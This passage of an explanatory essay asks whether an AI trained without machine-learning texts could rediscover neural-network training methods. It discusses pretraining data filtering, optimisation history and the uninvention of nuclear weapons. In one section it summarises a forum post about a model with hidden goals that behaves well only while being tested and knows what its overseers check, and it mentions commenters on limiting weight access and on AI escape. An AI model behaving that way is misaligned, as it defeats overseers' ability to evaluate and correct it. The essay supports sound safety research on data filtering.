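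The design also has weaknesses. Misdated text, or an old book with a modern introduction, can let in later knowledge. There is much less old text than new, so such a model is likely to be weaker than a current one. Its failures would then be hard to interpret, for the same reason as those of the small models above. Researchers would also have to teach it to program before it could run experiments. Ordinary programming examples are full of modern habits, so the teaching examples would have to be chosen as carefully as the original text.

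The best cutoff date depends on the trick. A test of whether a model could find momentum needs training text that ends before Polyak's 1964 paper. A test of Adam or batch normalisation could use text up to 2010, and the model would then know a good deal about computers and programming, but also about momentum and backpropagation. A later cutoff therefore gives a more capable searcher but tests less of the know-how.

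## What a system without machine-learning texts would still have

A developer could also leave a single subject out of a model's training text, instead of everything after a certain date. A model trained on current text without any machine-learning research would still have knowledge of modern physics, statistics and programming, and would lack only the know-how for training neural networks.

*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a post on an AI-safety forum, proposes nearly this for a different reason. Its author worries about a model that has goals of its own and behaves well only while people are testing it. To do this, the model would need to know that it is in training, how gradient descent works, roughly what architecture it has and what its overseers look for. The author thinks a model almost certainly couldn't work this out from scratch, and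 so suggests deleting the documents that explain it. A crude version would drop the main AI-safety research forums and the machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv, which the author guesses together contain about 80 per cent of the relevant material.

The post is about self-knowledge and deception rather than whether a model could build other models, but its central assumption is a claim about rediscovery. Part of that assumption looks doubtful, since AutoML-Zero's searches derived gradient descent from arithmetic. However, a model could not learn from any search over training programs what its overseers look for.

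The author answers four objections. The first is that many plans for making AI safe rely on models to help with the research, and a model that had never seen the field would be a poor assistant. The author replies that developers could train the model without the texts, test it, and only then teach it the subject. Two other objections are that research papers may improve general reasoning and that developers are running short of good text. The author thinks the amount of text removed is too small to matter much. The last objection is that a very capable system might infer whatever the filter removed, and the author says nobody knows yet. In the comments, one reader calls the removal of entire sites "too broad and too crude" and suggests having a language model pick out narrow topics, such as how people will test AIs for deception. That filter might serve the post's purpose, but it would leave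 every training trick in the data.

Even the broad version would leave many of them. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* explains layers, weights and the ReLU to physicists, and public code includes many training scripts that specify warm-up lengths and clipping thresholds. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98 per cent of its targets, but only 44 per cent of what it removed was on target. If a corpus contained a million documents on machine learning, such a filter would miss 20,000 of them and delete about 1.25 million harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge and found that filtering individual tokens does less damage to other abilities than filtering whole documents. A token-level filter could remove the passage on neural networks from a physics review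 and keep the physics.

Machine-learning knowledge could also leak back in if developers replaced the removed texts with output from an ordinary language model. For a similar reason, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), the makers of talkie avoided modern text-recognition models, which can insert present-day facts into old documents.

### Built with the methods it lacks

The developers would still train the system with AdamW, warm-up and normalisation layers. These methods would influence every weight in it, but the system couldn't describe any of them.

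Such a system might be able to recover some of the know-how from its own files. A commenter on the post suggests denying models access to their source code and weights, and the author replies that current models don't have this access by default. The training code would reveal the whole training method. The weights would reveal less, because the sizes of the tables and the learned scales of the normalisation layers show much of the architecture but not the learning-rate schedule. The files developers save to resume training usually also contain AdamW's two running averages for every weight. A fair test of rediscovery would have to withhold all these files as well as the texts.

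### Tricks that other fields record

Several training tricks come from outside machine learning, so a filter that spares mathematics would leave them in place. In 1951 the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro studied how to find the point where an unknown function crosses zero, using only noisy measurements. If the function rises with x, their method, stochastic approximation, is

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − aₙ · (noisy measurement at xₙ)

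When the measurement is a mini-batch gradient, this is ordinary training with learning rate aₙ. The standard conditions on the steps are

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … = ∞ and a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + … < ∞

The first condition lets the method travel any distance, and the second keeps the accumulated noise finite. Steps of 1/n meet both. A constant learning rate fails the second, so the weights keep jittering. The decay that evolved in AutoML-Zero also fails it, because the steps shrink only as 1/√n and their squares add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

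Optimisation textbooks cover Polyak's momentum and how much it helps. On a bowl-shaped loss that curves κ times as strongly in its steepest direction as in its shallowest, gradient descent with the best constant learning rate multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) at each step. Well-tuned momentum replaces κ in that formula with √κ, at least in the long run. For κ = 100, the factors are 0.980 and 0.818, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 115 steps without momentum and about 12 with it.

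In 1992 Polyak and Juditsky showed that averaging the successive values of x, a technique known in machine learning as weight averaging, makes stochastic approximation about as accurate in the long run as the best choice of steps would. Numerical mathematicians developed automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to a computer program line by line. Its reverse mode, which weather forecasters call the adjoint method, is a general form of backpropagation. A system that had texts on reverse mode could get the first-layer update by differentiating the network's program, whereas AutoML-Zero had to assemble that update from single instructions.

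A system that used these four methods would be recalling them from other subjects, not rediscovering them, though it would still have to notice that they apply to networks. For the rest, the record outside machine learning is thinner:

| Trick | Closest record in other fields | What seems to come only from training networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | Robust statistics limits the influence of any single outlier | Capping the length of the whole gradient |
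| Weight decay | Ridge regression penalises large coefficients | Keeping the decay outside Adam's division |
| Adam's scaling | Numerical methods rescale variables that differ in steepness | Dividing by a running average of squared gradients |
| Warm-up | Solvers for differential equations take small steps while the solution changes fast | Raising the rate on a fixed schedule at the start of a run |
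| Initialisation scale | Statistics gives the variance of a sum | The right scale for each kind of layer |
| Normalisation layers | Statisticians standardise data, and neuroscientists describe neurons that scale their response by their neighbours' activity | Normalising inside the network, layer after layer |
| Skip connections | Euler's method for differential equations computes x + h · f(x) at each step | The finding that the added x makes very deep networks trainable |
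| Scaling rules | Engineers test small models of ships and convert the results to full size | How the learning rate should change with width, and how to divide compute between model size and data |

Initialisation scale should be the easiest of these to recover. Someone who knows how variances add up, and who sees a signal grow a thousandfold at each layer, needs one more line of algebra to find the right scale. Warm-up, normalisation layers and skip connections are harder. Other fields use similar operations, but nothing in those fields indicates that they help a network learn, and people mostly noticed the likeness between skip connections and Euler's method after skip connections had succeeded. Scaling rules depend most on experience with networks. The rule that model size and data should grow in equal proportion came from measuring language models, and no other subject could supply it.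 Fixes for failures in large Transformers, such as QK-layernorm and z-loss, also appear to be known only from training those models.

Texts from other fields also recommend methods that don't suit large networks. Optimisation textbooks favour Newton's method for many smooth problems because it needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. But its basic form needs a table with one entry for every pair of weights. For a network with a million weights, that is 10¹² entries, or 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. The textbook would give the search a useful starting point, but the system would still have to find out by trial which parts to keep.

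*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a general mathematical argument that even a perfect filter leaves other data that can support the missing ability, and that the filter does not determine how quickly a model could learn that ability later.

### Filtering in biology

Better evidence on the effects of such a gap comes from another subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8 to 9 per cent of the total. On the harder of two tests of the missing knowledge, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

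Their general abilities hardly suffered. In a blog post, also called *Deep Ignorance*, the team said it was surprised that removing so much text did so little harm on most benchmarks. This supports the forum author's view of how much ability would be lost, although machine-learning texts overlap more with programming than the removed texts do, and developers particularly want to keep programming ability.

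O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on relevant papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text restored nothing. Filtering therefore seems to leave less knowledge behind than unlearning, which left clear traces of Dijkstra's algorithm in one model.

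Filters don't always work this well. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 per cent relative to chance, which left much of the ability intact.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could also use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. The team prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the same problem with online search tools, since a system with web access could look up the Adam optimizer.

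O'Brien's team suspects that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Training know-how includes both precise facts and general ideas. A filter could remove the usual β₂ of 0.999, but the idea of averaging several noisy readings would be harder to remove because it also appears in manuals on measurement.

The experiment also tested only recall of facts that people had established in laboratories, and the models had no laboratory. A system with a computer can run machine-learning experiments itself, so *Deep Ignorance* gives no reason to think that machine-learning knowledge would stay missing.

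### Search results as an open book

If a search found a trick, the system might use it the way the filtered models used the abstracts. Suppose its log contains two programs with losses of 3.05 and 2.91, and the second has one extra line that multiplies the learning rate by 0.999 after every step. A model with no knowledge of learning-rate decay can copy this line into its next program without knowing why it helps or storing the information in its weights. The models in the unlearning experiment likewise rebuilt most of the algorithms they had lost when the prompt explained every step.

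But the abstracts stated the answers in words, and the team had designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert who had the abstract. A log is mostly code and numbers. If two programs differ in six lines, a reader can't tell from their scores which line mattered, and the difference in scores may be noise or may disappear in a larger network. The team also put the right abstract in the prompt, while a search has to produce its own material first.

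The comparison therefore holds for using a trick but not for finding it. Withholding the texts would mainly delay the system, because it would lack each trick until a program containing it scored well. After that, the system could reuse the trick. It might never discover a method that doesn't improve results in small experiments, such as QK-layernorm.

### Reinventing nuclear weapons

People, too, can lose a practice or fail to pass it on. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire by doing and by working with others. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. They argue that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in a qualified sense, because later designers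 would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's historical evidence includes two attempts to copy the American atomic bomb, described in a reprint of their study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project, and many times the 70 people its leader had first asked for. Britain took five years, even though it had scientists who had worked on the American bomb. A 1944 plan had foreseen fewer than 400 staff for British atomic research, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they conclude that reinvention would be "much harder than commonly thought".

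They don't express this as a number of years, because each country also had to produce its own nuclear material and the programmes differed in urgency and resources. They also caution against overstating the difficulty, because later teams know the task is possible, other industries have some of the same skills, and a cruder design might need less skill.

A system without machine-learning texts would start with less information than the Soviet team, since it would have no description of what it had to build. If its developers had followed the forum post strictly, it might even lack the information that anyone had ever trained a large network, or that it was one itself. It would be closer to the first American team, which had most of the relevant physics at the start and still badly underestimated the engineering.

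Access to the literature would not have given the system the tacit knowledge used in training networks either. Zimmer's agent could read papers freely but still needed written rules for running experiments.

The comparison with weapons making fails because a failed program in a search like AutoML-Zero's wastes only a moment of computing time. Code can also be copied exactly, whereas weapons makers could never specify a part completely enough to guarantee that the next one would be the same. Trial and error could therefore replace much of the skill that took the Soviet and British teams years to acquire. This advantage shrinks as networks grow, because no search can run thousands of trials as large as Lion's final tests. At that size, the system would depend more on judgement about which few runs are worth doing, and it would have had little chance to develop that judgement.

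### Compute, data, code and a score

Such a project needs more than knowledge. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists materials, money, processing plants and a test site, as well as specialists, among the requirements of a nuclear programme. The system would need fewer things than a nuclear programme does.

A system without machine-learning texts would need plenty of compute to rediscover how to train neural networks, as the earlier searches did. A developer who wanted to prevent this might do better to limit compute than to filter texts, because a quota on processor time is easier to check than a filter that missed 20,000 documents.

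It would also need data files, since a language model can't reliably recite its training text. It could generate some data itself, as AutoML-Zero did with random teacher networks, but methods that work on such data may not work on language or photographs.

The system would have to write and run programs. A commenter on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* wishes developers would filter out programming as well, to make it harder for an AI to escape, but doubts they will, because coding ability is among the main economic reasons for building these models. So the system would probably program well. Common machine-learning libraries offer AdamW as a single command, and NVIDIA's software for its chips includes ready-made routines for normalisation and attention. Experimenters would have to remove these from the system's computer, and its programs would then run more slowly until it had written good replacements.

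Finally, the system would need a score for comparing training methods. It would learn from statistics textbooks to test on held-out data, but not which network sizes, learning rates and run lengths to include, so it would probably begin with the test that needed the least compute to show clear differences.
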